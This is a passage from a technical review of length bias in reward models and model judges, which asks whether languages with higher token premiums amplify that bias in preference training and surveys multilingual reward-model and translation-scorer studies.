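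Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data. The developers of the newer models curated their preference pairs to remove the advantage of verbose answers, and this seems to have overcorrected. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not train the same model with and without the curation, and DeBERTa also differs from the other models in age and architecture. Curation alone cannot determine the size of the effect, since the three Skywork models share a training procedure but their losses range from 7.5 to 13.9 points.

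On RewardBench 2, scores from all five models correlated positively with response length, even those from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the largest penalty in mathematics. This can still be consistent with the reversal. In the simple model above, c is positive if longer responses in the benchmark tend to be better, and a positive c can outweigh a negative b.

Pooling different prompts also inflates the correlation. For the AlpacaEval responses, Fein and colleagues found an average absolute correlation across the five reward models of 0.32 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation is more relevant to preference training, which compares responses to the same prompt.

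Even among responses to the same prompt, the Skywork models scored longer ones slightly higher on general instructions, while they penalised verbose answers in mathematics. Their length slope may depend on the task, or the longer AlpacaEval responses may have been a little better. In either case, a slope measured on one kind of text does not reliably predict the slope on another.

### Language models as judges

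Model judges often supply the labels that reward models learn from, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, wrote each answer and a longer version that elaborated on it without adding new facts. The original answers averaged 64 words and the longer versions 178. The judges could pick either version or declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one.

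Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

Soumik also cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40 per cent of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges picked the complete version in at least 88 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 picked it every time, so it did not simply favour short answers. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred complete answers but also preferred padded ones.

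The evidence for a bias towards short answers is weak. A score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless the judge declared nearly all the other pairs ties. Also, in 16 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, which keeps the direction right but mixes pairs where the longer answer was padded with pairs where it was the original. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with net differences of 22 and 20 pairs, are much harder to attribute to chance.

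The instructions to the judge also affected the scores. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and ratings on five criteria, and ran each comparison in both orders, Claude's score rose to +0.14 and GPT-4o's to +0.28. Developers who use one of these models to label a dataset could therefore end up rewarding or penalising padding, depending on the prompt they choose.

### Tokens, words or characters

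Researchers measure length in different units. Singhal et al. and Bharadwaj et al. count tokens, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, and Fein et al. give the lengths of their mathematics answers in words. The choice makes little difference in English, because the counts rise together. In the mathematics experiment, the correct answers grew from 171 to 477 words, or from roughly 210 to 590 tokens at about 1.2 tokens per word. Both counts increased by a factor of 2.8, and the number of characters must have grown by a similar factor.

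The accuracy of Skywork-Qwen-8B fell by 13.9 points as all these counts increased. The cause could be any of these counts or something else that changed with them, such as the number of sentences or the style of the explanation. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, argues that length bias comes partly from redundant phrasing and wordy transitions as well as from token counts. If that also holds for ordinary reward models, part of the measured length bias is a reaction to padding, which a faithful translation does not add.

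The experiments described here used almost only English text, so they cannot show which unit of length the scores depend on. An experiment that could show this would have to change one count while holding the others fixed. Translation can change the token count while keeping the information the same, but a reward model may also score the new language differently for reasons unrelated to length.

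## Whether length bias would act more strongly in languages that need more tokens

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points for every extra token. An extra English sentence of 20 tokens then adds 0.04 to the score. In a language with a token premium of 3, the same sentence takes 60 tokens and adds 0.12. Preference training would push that language harder towards long answers. This conclusion rests on four premises:

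1. The score depends on length when quality is fixed.
2. The length that matters is the number of tokens.
3. The length slope, in points per token, is the same in every language.
4. Training compares responses in a way that lets the difference between languages reach the policy.

Experiments in English support the first premise for many reward models, although some models favour long responses and others short ones. The other three premises concern languages other than English, where there is much less evidence. Much of the last premise can be checked with arithmetic.

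### What cancels and what remains

Suppose the score of a response is

score = quality + a + b × tokens

where a is a bonus that every response in the language receives and b is the length slope. For two responses in the same language, the difference in score is

score(A) − score(B) = quality(A) − quality(B) + b × (tokens(A) − tokens(B))

The bonus a is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in Bradley-Terry training, in GRPO groups, and when choosing the best of several answers, but the slope b does not. In PPO, a cancels once the value model has learned to predict it.

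Translation into a language that needs more tokens adds more tokens to a longer answer than to a shorter one. Take two English answers of 200 and 300 tokens. At a premium of 3 they become 600 and 900 tokens, so the shorter one gains 400 tokens and the longer one 600. If each token adds 0.002 to the score, the shorter answer's score rises by 0.8 and the longer one's by 1.2, which increases the longer answer's advantage by 0.4.

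This difference can change which answer gets the higher reward. The longer answer gains 0.2 from length alone in English and 0.6 in the other language. If the shorter answer scores 0.4 higher apart from length, its total reward is 0.2 higher in English but 0.2 lower in translation. The Bradley-Terry probability that it is the preferred answer falls from 55 to 45 per cent, although the content is the same.

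With these numbers, any premium above 2 reverses the order. In Serval's comparison of six tokenizers, Hindi's premium was above 2 with the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek tokenizers and below 2 with the other three. The order of the same two Hindi answers could therefore depend on the reward model's tokenizer.

A constant bonus matters when training compares languages with each other. If an English answer of 200 tokens and its 600-token translation are equally good, the translation scores 0.8 higher. A developer who filters training data with a single score threshold would therefore keep more of the translations. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that acceptance rates for the same content under one threshold differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, although they did not test whether token counts were the cause. A policy that can choose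 its language could also gain 0.8 by switching to the longer one, without improving the answer.

### Linear, logarithmic and levelling-off effects

The example assumes that every token adds the same amount to the reward, however long the response already is. Other relationships between length and reward give different results. The table uses the same two answers, with the shorter one again better by 0.4. A positive lead means that the better answer wins.

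| Length bonus | Bonus in English (200 and 300 tokens) | Bonus at a premium of 3 (600 and 900 tokens) | Lead of the shorter answer in English | Lead at a premium of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 per token | 0.40 and 0.60 | 1.20 and 1.80 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 × ln(tokens) | 2.65 and 2.85 | 3.20 and 3.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.002 per token up to 400, then flat | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.40 |

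With a logarithmic bonus, length bias is equally strong in the two languages. Tripling the token count adds 0.5 × ln 3, or 0.55, to every answer's score, which cancels when both answers are in the same language. The difference in bonus depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, and translation doesn't change that ratio if both answers have the same premium. If the shorter answer has a premium of 3 and the longer one only 2.5, perhaps because it quotes many English commands, the shorter one gains 0.5 × ln(3/2.5), or 0.09, relative to the longer one. When the answers are in different languages, the one in the language that needs more tokens keeps the full 0.55.

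If the length bonus levels off at 400 tokens, the language that needs more tokens can have less length bias than English. Both translated answers in the table are past 400 tokens, so they get the same bonus and the better answer scores the full 0.4 higher. For answers short enough to stay below 400 tokens in both languages, the bias would still triple.

There is some evidence that the effect of length on reward levels off. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from the response's token count alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

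If the same curve applied at a premium of 3, the effect would depend on how long the answers were. English answers of 20 and 30 tokens would become 60 and 90 tokens in translation, which are still on the steep part of the curve, so the longer answer's advantage would triple. Answers of 40 and 80 tokens would become 120 and 240, and the length bias present in English would almost disappear. Answers of 200 and 300 tokens would show little length bias in either language.

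But the curve does not control for quality. Very short answers may score badly because they leave out something important, which would make the first part of the curve steep even without length bias. The evidence for a logarithmic effect is no stronger. Shen and colleagues plotted scores against the logarithm of length, but a rising trend on that scale is also compatible with a linear effect.

### Why dividing by the group's spread does not help

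GRPO divides the distance between each response's reward and the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If the responses differed only in length, this would solve the problem, because tripling every token count would triple both the distances and the standard deviation, leaving the advantages unchanged. But translation does not triple the differences in quality, so length would still have more influence on the advantages in languages that need more tokens.

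Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group, and length varies independently of it with a standard deviation of 50 tokens in English. At a reward of 0.002 per token, length contributes a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the two are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the reward is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, and length accounts for about 6 per cent of it. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the standard deviation of length is 150 tokens, which contributes 0.3. The variance of the reward is then 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and length accounts for 36 per cent of it.

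In English, a response of average length whose quality is one standard deviation above the mean has an advantage of 0.97. A response of average quality that is one standard deviation longer than the mean has an advantage of 0.24. In the other language, the two advantages are 0.80 and 0.60, so the policy gets a weaker signal about quality and a stronger one about length. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards scales the contributions of quality and length by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio.

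More generally, if length supplies a share s of the reward variance in English, then at a premium of p it supplies

p²s / (1 − s + p²s)

The share in English may be smaller than 6 per cent. In the simple model above, the share is the square of the correlation between score and length within a prompt. Fein and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 on general instructions, which gives a share of 1 per cent. That share would rise to about 8 per cent at a premium of 3. On grade-school mathematics problems, with 64 generated answers to each, they found an average of 0.076.

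For Skywork-Llama-8B, which uses Llama 3's tokenizer, the correlation of 0.13 on general instructions corresponds to 1.7 per cent of the variance. If all four premises held, the premiums Serval measured for this tokenizer would raise that share to about 4 per cent in French, 11 per cent in Hindi and 55 per cent in Khmer.

These calculated shares probably overstate the effect, because they treat the whole correlation as bias, although some of the longer answers may have been better. The Khmer figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that the length effect stays linear up to answers with 8.5 times as many tokens as the English ones. If the effect levels off anywhere, it is likely to do so within that range.

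### Reward models that favour short answers

All these effects change direction if the slope is −0.002 per token. Suppose a 300-token answer about renewing a passport lists the necessary documents, and a 200-token answer omits them. If the list makes the longer answer better by 0.4, that answer still scores 0.2 higher in English. At a premium of 3, its extra length lowers its score by 0.6, so it scores 0.2 lower than the shorter answer. In the language with more tokens, training would then favour answers that leave out useful information. The shares of variance stay the same, because squaring the slope removes its sign.

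The effect of switching languages also reverses. The 600-token translation now scores 0.8 below the equally good English original, so a policy that can choose its language gets a higher reward for answering in English.

The direction of length bias could also vary within one reward model, as it seemed to for the Skywork models between general instructions and mathematics. If the premises held for these models, general answers in a language with a high token premium could become longer and mathematical explanations shorter.

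### Whether the slope is the same in every language

When both responses are in the same language, the effect of a given piece of extra content depends on the slope per token multiplied by the premium. If a language had a premium of 3 but a slope only a third of the English one, the extra content would have the same effect as in English.

A reward model with enough preference data in a language could learn such a slope for that language. If a developer translated English preference pairs into a language that needs three times as many tokens and kept the labels, each difference in length would triple in tokens, but the longer response would win just as often. The slope that best fits the translated pairs would therefore be a third of the slope that fits the originals.

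An equal slope is more plausible if the reward model was trained on few preference pairs in the language and applies what it learned from English. This is probably the case for many languages with high token premiums. But if the model processes a language poorly, what it learned from English may also transfer poorly, so the slope in that language could be weaker or erratic.

In the available measurements, the preference for longer answers does not rise steadily with the token premium. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared how often human raters and language models prompted to act as judges preferred the longer of two answers. The model judges did so more often than the humans by 7.5 percentage points in English and 8.1 in Urdu, but less often by 2.8 points in Hindi and 0.7 in Yoruba. Separately trained reward models may behave differently from these prompted judges.

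The spread of scores is another indirect check. In the GRPO example, the standard deviation of the reward rises from 0.41 in English to 0.50 at a premium of 3. But Zhou and colleagues found that actual reward models' scores for the same set of content varied most in English. This is only weak evidence against a large length effect in the other languages. If the reward models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones outside English, the spread from quality would shrink, which could mask an increase in the spread from length.

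### Splitting the same text into more tokens

A language's token premium affects length bias in an ordinary reward model only if the model's scores depend on the number of tokens. They might instead depend on the number of sentences, paragraphs or list items, which a faithful translation leaves almost unchanged. For example, if a reward model favours answers with many list items, a high token premium does not strengthen that preference.

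The length effect could also come partly from tokens and partly from the amount of content. If each accounted for half of the effect in the English example, the longer answer's advantage at a premium of 3 would be 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the two translated answers would tie.

Measuring length in tokens does not show that a reward model responds to the number of tokens. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) adjusts for length differences between sentences in a test of social stereotypes, with length measured in tokens by each reward model's own tokenizer. But the sentences are in English, so the adjustment cannot separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the number of words.

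A direct test would give one reward model the same text, split into different numbers of tokens. The vocabulary usually allows this. A tokenizer may normally encode "newest" as one token, but an experimenter can feed the model the six letters separately. The 200-token and 300-token English answers could become 600 and 900 tokens without changing their words. If the model adds 0.002 per token, the longer answer's advantage from length should grow from 0.2 to 0.6. If the model responds only to words or information, the advantage should stay at 0.2. The experiment needs both answers because the unusual splitting could itself change an answer's score, regardless of length bias.

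No published study appears to have done this with a reward model. The closest experiments use chat models. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split more finely than usual. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 per cent of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8 per cent with one token per character. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the least robust of the three, kept 73.1 and 62.0 per cent.

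The researchers also varied how finely they split the text by using BPE dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. Performance generally declined as the number of tokens grew. The same method could split one answer into progressively more tokens, producing a series of versions for a reward model to score.

These results show that a chat model can often recover words from unfamiliar pieces. A reward model built on a similar network might therefore estimate a text's length in words, however the text is split. However, Zheng and colleagues also found evidence that the models treat unusual splits as misspellings. A reward model might lower the score of a re-split answer because it looks misspelled, and that drop would not show how the number of tokens affects the score.

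One difficulty is that a model normally sees only one way of splitting a given word in training. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimated how having a string in the vocabulary as a single token changes the probability a model assigns to its characters. In models with 850 million parameters, having the token made the same characters about 2.7 times as probable on average. The study measured probabilities rather than rewards, but it shows that a change of tokens can affect a model's output even when the text is identical.

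Replacing common names in an answer with rare ones would usually add tokens without changing the number of words, and it would avoid the artificial splits. But *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that most of the ten reward models it tested gave higher scores to more frequent words, so rare names could lower the score for a reason unrelated to length. Re-splitting has a similar problem if it turns common words into unusual fragments.

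Two controls would make the test more informative. The first would compare splits with the same number of tokens but different boundaries, to show how much the score depends on the choice of pieces. The second would use two reward models with opposite length biases, such as DeBERTa, which favoured verbose answers in the mathematics experiment, and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalised them. Apparent misspellings should lower both models' scores, while a response to the token count should raise one model's scores and lower the other's. Training a reward model on randomly split text would make the splits familiar, but would also weaken the link between token count and preference that the experiment is meant to detect.

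An experiment with English dialects suggests that the tokenizer may not explain every gap. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine chat models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, first with the normal tokenizer and then with one token per character. The models tended to be less accurate on the African American Vernacular English versions. Switching to characters widened the gap in five models and narrowed it in four, with no significant change overall. However, in a set of paired tweets, the dialects differed by only 0.07 tokens per word on average. Because the switch had so little difference in token counts to remove, the result is weak evidence about languages with a premium of 3.

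## Tests of reward models and automated judges across languages

No published experiment appears to have measured a reward model's length slope separately in each language. Several studies have compared reward models and automated judges across languages, but most measured accuracy or average scores. Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, and it mainly reflects how well the model recognises quality. A difference in average scores for the same content, whether or not extra tokens cause it, is a constant shift that cancels when training compares responses in one language. Because the length slope does not cancel, only measuring it would give direct evidence about the argument.

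### Accuracy

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy in English and 22 other languages. They translated RewardBench, an English test of reward models, with Google Translate, had people check the results and removed badly translated pairs, which left about 2,870 preference pairs in each of the 22 languages. Language models prompted to act as judges were on average 3 per cent less accurate in these languages than in English. The drop was more than 8 per cent for trained reward models and for models that score responses with DPO's implicit reward.

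The drop in accuracy varied by task and model. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points on ordinary conversation and 2.3 points on reasoning. URM-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, lost 20.8 points on conversation, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6.

Some of these gaps look like an effect of token counts. BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2, scored 74.4 per cent in French and 60.9 per cent in Hindi, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap for URM-Llama-3.1-8B was 4.0 points. Serval found a much higher token premium for Hindi with Qwen3's tokenizer than with Llama 3's. Qwen3 is a later model than Qwen 2, but BTRM probably also splits Hindi into more tokens than URM does. A shortage of Hindi training text could, however, explain BTRM's larger gap by itself.

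Other results favour this rival explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven language models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. Accuracy was highest in the European languages, lower in the Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Chinese therefore ranked below French, although French takes more tokens than Chinese with five of the six tokenizers in Serval's comparison. Accuracy also fell further below the English level in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. A lack of knowledge of a language and its culture would produce that pattern, but token counts might also contribute, since mathematical notation stays much the same in translation.

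In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to questions about images. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, has more than 60,000 preference pairs in 25 languages. GPT-5 chose the better answer in 81.7 per cent of English pairs and 80.6 per cent of Kazakh ones. For Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, the figures were 69.6 and 62.0 per cent. Most of the 22 models did worst in Kazakh, the only one of the 25 languages that the researchers class as low-resource. They say tokenization likely contributes to the differences between models, but they did not test this.

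The quality of machine translation can also affect benchmark scores. Laskar and colleagues translated their benchmark with Gemini 3 Pro, then repeated part of the test with translations from weaker Gemini models. The average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8 to 58.1 per cent with the weakest translator. Gureja and colleagues also found that reward models did better on better translations. If translation is less reliable in languages with little training text, a translated benchmark will understate a judge's ability in those languages.

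### Average scores for the same content

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou and colleagues measured constant shifts in scores. They used the English RewardBench and its translations, with 100 items per language in each of four categories: chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. Four language models judged each response on a scale from 1 to 5, with instructions translated into the language of the response. Four trained reward models scored the same responses without instructions. The researchers standardized each reward model's scores so that zero is that model's overall average.

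| Language | Judges, mean rating | Reward models, mean standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |

The reward models gave English the lowest average score of all 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency.

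The study did not test token counts as a cause. As a rough check, the next table compares its scores with Serval's premiums for three of the reward models. It omits the fourth, which is based on Gemma 2, because Serval's table does not include that model's tokenizer. Both Llama models use Llama 3's tokenizer. The premium for Qwen comes from Qwen3, a later model than the one tested.

| | English | Chinese | French | Hindi |
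|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium, Llama 3 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 2.63 |
| Mean score, Skywork-Llama-8B | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Mean score, URM-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| Token premium, Qwen3 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.56 | 4.56 |
| Mean score, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | −0.46 | −0.81 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rise with the token premium, as they would if each token added to the score. URM-Llama-3.1-8B receives the same tokens but gives French the lowest score of the four languages. BTRM-Qwen-2-7B scores Chinese well below English, although the two take almost equal numbers of tokens. All three models give Hindi the highest score, which is consistent with an effect of either token counts or scarce training text, and four languages are too few to tell which.

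Zhou and colleagues propose a different cause, the reward model's uncertainty. They measured it by the negative log-likelihood of each response, summed over its tokens, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Languages with higher totals tended to receive higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

However, the total is hard to distinguish from a token count. For URM-Llama-3.1-8B, the average total was 9,441 nats in Hebrew and 3,603 in English (a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms). The averages per token were almost equal, at 34.0 and 33.5. Dividing the totals by these averages gives about 278 tokens for a Hebrew response and 107 for an English one. The Hebrew total is therefore 2.6 times as high almost entirely because the Hebrew text has 2.6 times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues chose the total because, they argue, an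 unfamiliar language is both more surprising and split into more tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens hides the surprise. That is a fair objection to the average, but the total still mixes surprise with token count.

The values per token are also implausibly high. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would average 11.8 nats, and a working language model should average far less. A value above 33 suggests an error in the calculation or an unusual unit, so the link between this measure and uncertainty is doubtful. The researchers also tried measures that use no token probabilities, such as how much a judge's verdicts varied when it repeated the task. These measures had correlations of 0.43 to 0.73 with the scores, which better supports the researchers' explanation.

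One of their regressions is evidence against token count as the main cause. For Skywork-Llama-8B on the harder chat items, the summed log-likelihood explained 1.4 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the language as a predictor raised this to 20.5 per cent. If the sum is close to a token count, a single slope per token explains very little here, even for the reward model whose averages closely followed the premium.

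Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected response from each pair, which suggests another explanation. A reward model that fails to detect faults in a language will score bad responses in it too highly, whatever their length. URM-Llama-3.1-8B gave rejected Hebrew chat responses some of its highest scores, and it picked the preferred response in only 56 per cent of Hebrew chat pairs, compared with 97 per cent in English. But it scored rejected Greek chat responses just as highly, despite an accuracy of 85 per cent, so missed faults are probably not the whole explanation. Scoring the preferred responses as well would help distinguish missed faults from a constant shift, which should raise the scores of both kinds of response equally.

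The shift is not entirely constant. When the researchers subtracted each language's average from its scores, the largest difference in acceptance rates between languages fell from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points, averaged over reward models and categories. After this correction, 18.8 per cent of the remaining variation came from items that scored differently depending on the language. Any difference in length slope between languages would be part of this variation, mixed with the effects of translation errors and missed faults.

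Prompted judges often show the opposite preference when they compare answers in different languages. When *Fairness or Fluency?* paired an English answer with one in another language, most judges tended to prefer English if the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, only some judges still preferred English. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower ratings to languages with little training text. These tests differ in their tasks and in whether the judge sees one answer or two, so they do not refute the higher scores that Zhou and colleagues found. But an account based on token counts would have to explain why extra tokens raise scores in one setting and lower them in another.

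### Indirect evidence on length

Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring how scores change with length within each language. They ran separate regressions for each language, relating a response's score to its summed log-likelihood, which generally grows with length. For URM-Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was significantly negative in all 23 languages on the harder chat items and significantly positive in all 23 on the safety items. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model and category had significantly positive slopes in some languages and significantly negative slopes in others.

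The direction of the relationship thus depended far more on the model and the task than on the language. The paper gives averages and counts instead of a slope for each language, so its results provide little information about the relationship's strength. The regressions also compare responses to different prompts without holding quality fixed, so they cannot show whether the slope per token is equal across languages or whether any part of it is length bias.

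MM-JudgeBench measures length bias by how often a judge prefers an answer that is longer but wrong. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figure was 39.3 per cent on the general image questions. The published definition fits two readings of this figure, which is too high to be a share of all pairs because the judge was wrong in only 31.2 per cent of them. If it is the share of the judge's errors that favoured the longer answer, most errors favoured the shorter one. If it is the error rate on pairs in which the wrong answer was longer, the judge did worse than usual on those pairs, which would suggest a bias towards length.

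On the benchmark's questions about charts, the same judge had a length bias of 65.4 per cent. However, the judge was counted as wrong on these questions when it disagreed with GPT-5, so any preference GPT-5 has for longer or shorter answers would affect the result. The table for open models averages the measure over all languages, so it cannot be used to compare languages with high and low token premiums.

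Laskar and colleagues reported position bias, the change in a judge's accuracy when the two answers swap places, separately for English and the other languages. For the InternVL-3.5 models, it averaged 15.8 percentage points in English and 31.2 in the other languages. The averages were 5.1 and 10.0 for Gemma 3, and 11.0 and 14.4 for Qwen3-VL.

The order of the answers has nothing to do with tokenization. Judges probably rely more on irrelevant features such as order when they cannot tell which answer is better, and they might rely more on length for the same reason. A stronger length bias in languages with high token premiums would therefore not be enough to show that the tokenizer is the cause, because a poor understanding of those languages could produce the same result.

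### Reward models trained on English and on other languages

In one experiment, policies trained with different reward models wrote responses of strikingly different lengths. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) collected human preferences and trained two reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first learned from English data on general questions, science and programming, and the second from data in 13 other languages, with Chinese making up 30 per cent of the pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy, again starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A third policy learned from an older English reward model, also by Nvidia.

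The table gives the average number of characters per response on three benchmarks, all of them essentially in English.

| Policy | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,828 | 3,020 | 3,790 |
| With the English reward model | 6,920 | 10,203 | 13,133 |
| With the multilingual reward model | 1,830 | 2,946 | 3,607 |
| With the older English reward model | 2,310 | 3,558 | 4,154 |

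With the English reward model, responses became more than three times as long. With the multilingual one, their length stayed the same on MT-Bench and fell by 2.5 and 4.8 per cent on the other two benchmarks. When a user asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the policy with the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, a line-by-line explanation, a list of software and tips for composing.

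The two reward models also treated length differently on RM-Bench, another English benchmark. Each picked the correct answer about 85 per cent of the time when the correct and incorrect answers were both concise. When the incorrect answer was verbose and the correct one concise, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent for the English reward model and 78.3 per cent for the multilingual one. This is a length effect, since the correctness of each answer was held fixed. But the test compares two reward models on English text, whereas the argument about token premiums concerns one reward model on text in different languages.

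The preference data offers a simpler explanation than tokenization. Preferred responses in the English data were longer than rejected ones by 8.7 per cent for general questions, 10.6 per cent for science and 19.4 per cent for programming, compared with 3.6 per cent in the multilingual data. The researchers counted characters, but counting tokens should give similar percentages, because a language's token premium multiplies the lengths of both responses. A higher premium cannot explain the smaller difference in the multilingual data.

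The datasets differed in other ways too:

- Different companies supplied the annotators, and those for the multilingual data more often judged two responses to be nearly equal. The guidelines told annotators to lean towards the shorter response in a tie, which may have reduced the length difference in that data.
- The multilingual prompts came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Most of the English prompts came from a newer one.
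- Each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's data. The published settings are 430 steps for the policy with the English reward model and 90 steps, at a higher learning rate, for the one with the multilingual reward model.

The policy trained with the older English reward model ran for 100 steps at the same learning rate as the multilingual one, and its responses grew 26 per cent longer on MT-Bench. Training time alone therefore does not explain why responses did not grow with the multilingual reward model, although the older reward model also differed in its data and starting point.

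Tokenization could have had some influence, because a reward model trained on languages with higher premiums may learn a smaller slope per token and then apply it to English. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the premiums of Chinese and French would reduce the slope to 76 and 63 per cent of its English value, respectively. The multilingual reward model lost only about a quarter as much accuracy as the English one (6.4 points against 24.8). Accuracy does not change in exact proportion to the slope, and some of the other languages have higher premiums, but the smaller length difference in the data is the more likely cause of the smaller loss.

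The experiment is also evidence that preferences transfer between languages. The multilingual reward model was trained without English preference data, yet it scored 82.4 per cent overall on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9 per cent for the English one. It also responded weakly to length in English text. A strong length bias learned from English could likewise carry over to other languages, which would make equal slopes more plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test transfer from English.

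### Translation scorers

The most direct measurements of a length effect in several languages are of programs that score translations. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied scorers that estimate a translation's quality from the source text and the translation, without a reference translation. Some were models trained on human ratings, such as CometKiwi and Google's MetricX-24. Others were language models prompted to find and grade errors.

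In the first experiment, the researchers took English documents with professional translations into ten languages. They scored the first segment of each document, which was one or two sentences, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. They treated the translations as free of errors, so the score should have stayed level. On a scale from 0 to 100, all six scorers gave five segments a lower score than one in every language. Depending on the language, the drop was between 4.0 and 8.0 points for MetricX-24 and between 1.5 and 5.6 for CometKiwi. Qwen3-8B, a prompted language model, had the largest drops, from 5.4 to 13.5 points.

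A few real mistakes in the translations could explain part of this. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so an 8-point drop would require two minor errors in the four added segments, and the largest drop would require more than three. That many errors would be a lot for professional translations revised by a second translator, so most of the effect is probably a penalty for length.

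The penalty did not clearly follow the languages' token counts. The MetricX-24 score was lower with five segments than with one for 90.7 per cent of the Japanese documents, 82.2 per cent of the French, 75.7 per cent of the Hindi and 68.8 per cent of the Arabic. Each language had only 37 to 54 documents, so these percentages have a standard error of around 6 points. Adding segments also added words and information, not only tokens.

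Zhang and colleagues trace the penalty in MetricX-24 to its training data. Human raters subtract points for every error, and longer passages have more room for errors, so perfect ratings were rare for long passages. The model had apparently learned to predict errors in long texts. To test this, they trained a version that predicted errors per unit of length and multiplied the prediction by the length. This version had a smaller length effect on passages of more than three segments. On standard tests, its agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original's, slightly better on single sentences and slightly worse on the longest passages.

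This kind of length normalization does not inherently favour any language. Suppose a translation has two errors in 100 tokens, and another tokenizer splits the same text into 300 tokens. The training target falls from 0.02 to 0.0067 errors per token, but multiplying by the new length gives two errors again. The method suits this task because the total number of errors tends to grow with length, whereas there is no comparable reason to expect a chatbot's answer to get better as it gets longer.

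The second experiment held the source text fixed. A language model wrote several versions of each translation, and the researchers paired a longer version with a shorter one of similar quality. Two professional annotators assessed each pair without being told which version was shorter. The pair stayed in the test only if both judged the versions equal. This left 1,759 pairs, 844 translated from English and 915 into English. A scorer without length bias should prefer the shorter version half the time.

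The table gives the percentage of preferences for the shorter version. The first five columns cover translations from English, for which the scorer compares two texts in the named language.

| Scorer | German | French | Chinese | Hindi | Arabic | All ten, from English | All ten, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 47.3 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| CometKiwi | 41.8 | 57.5 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 |
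| xCOMET-XL | 48.4 | 58.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 45.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
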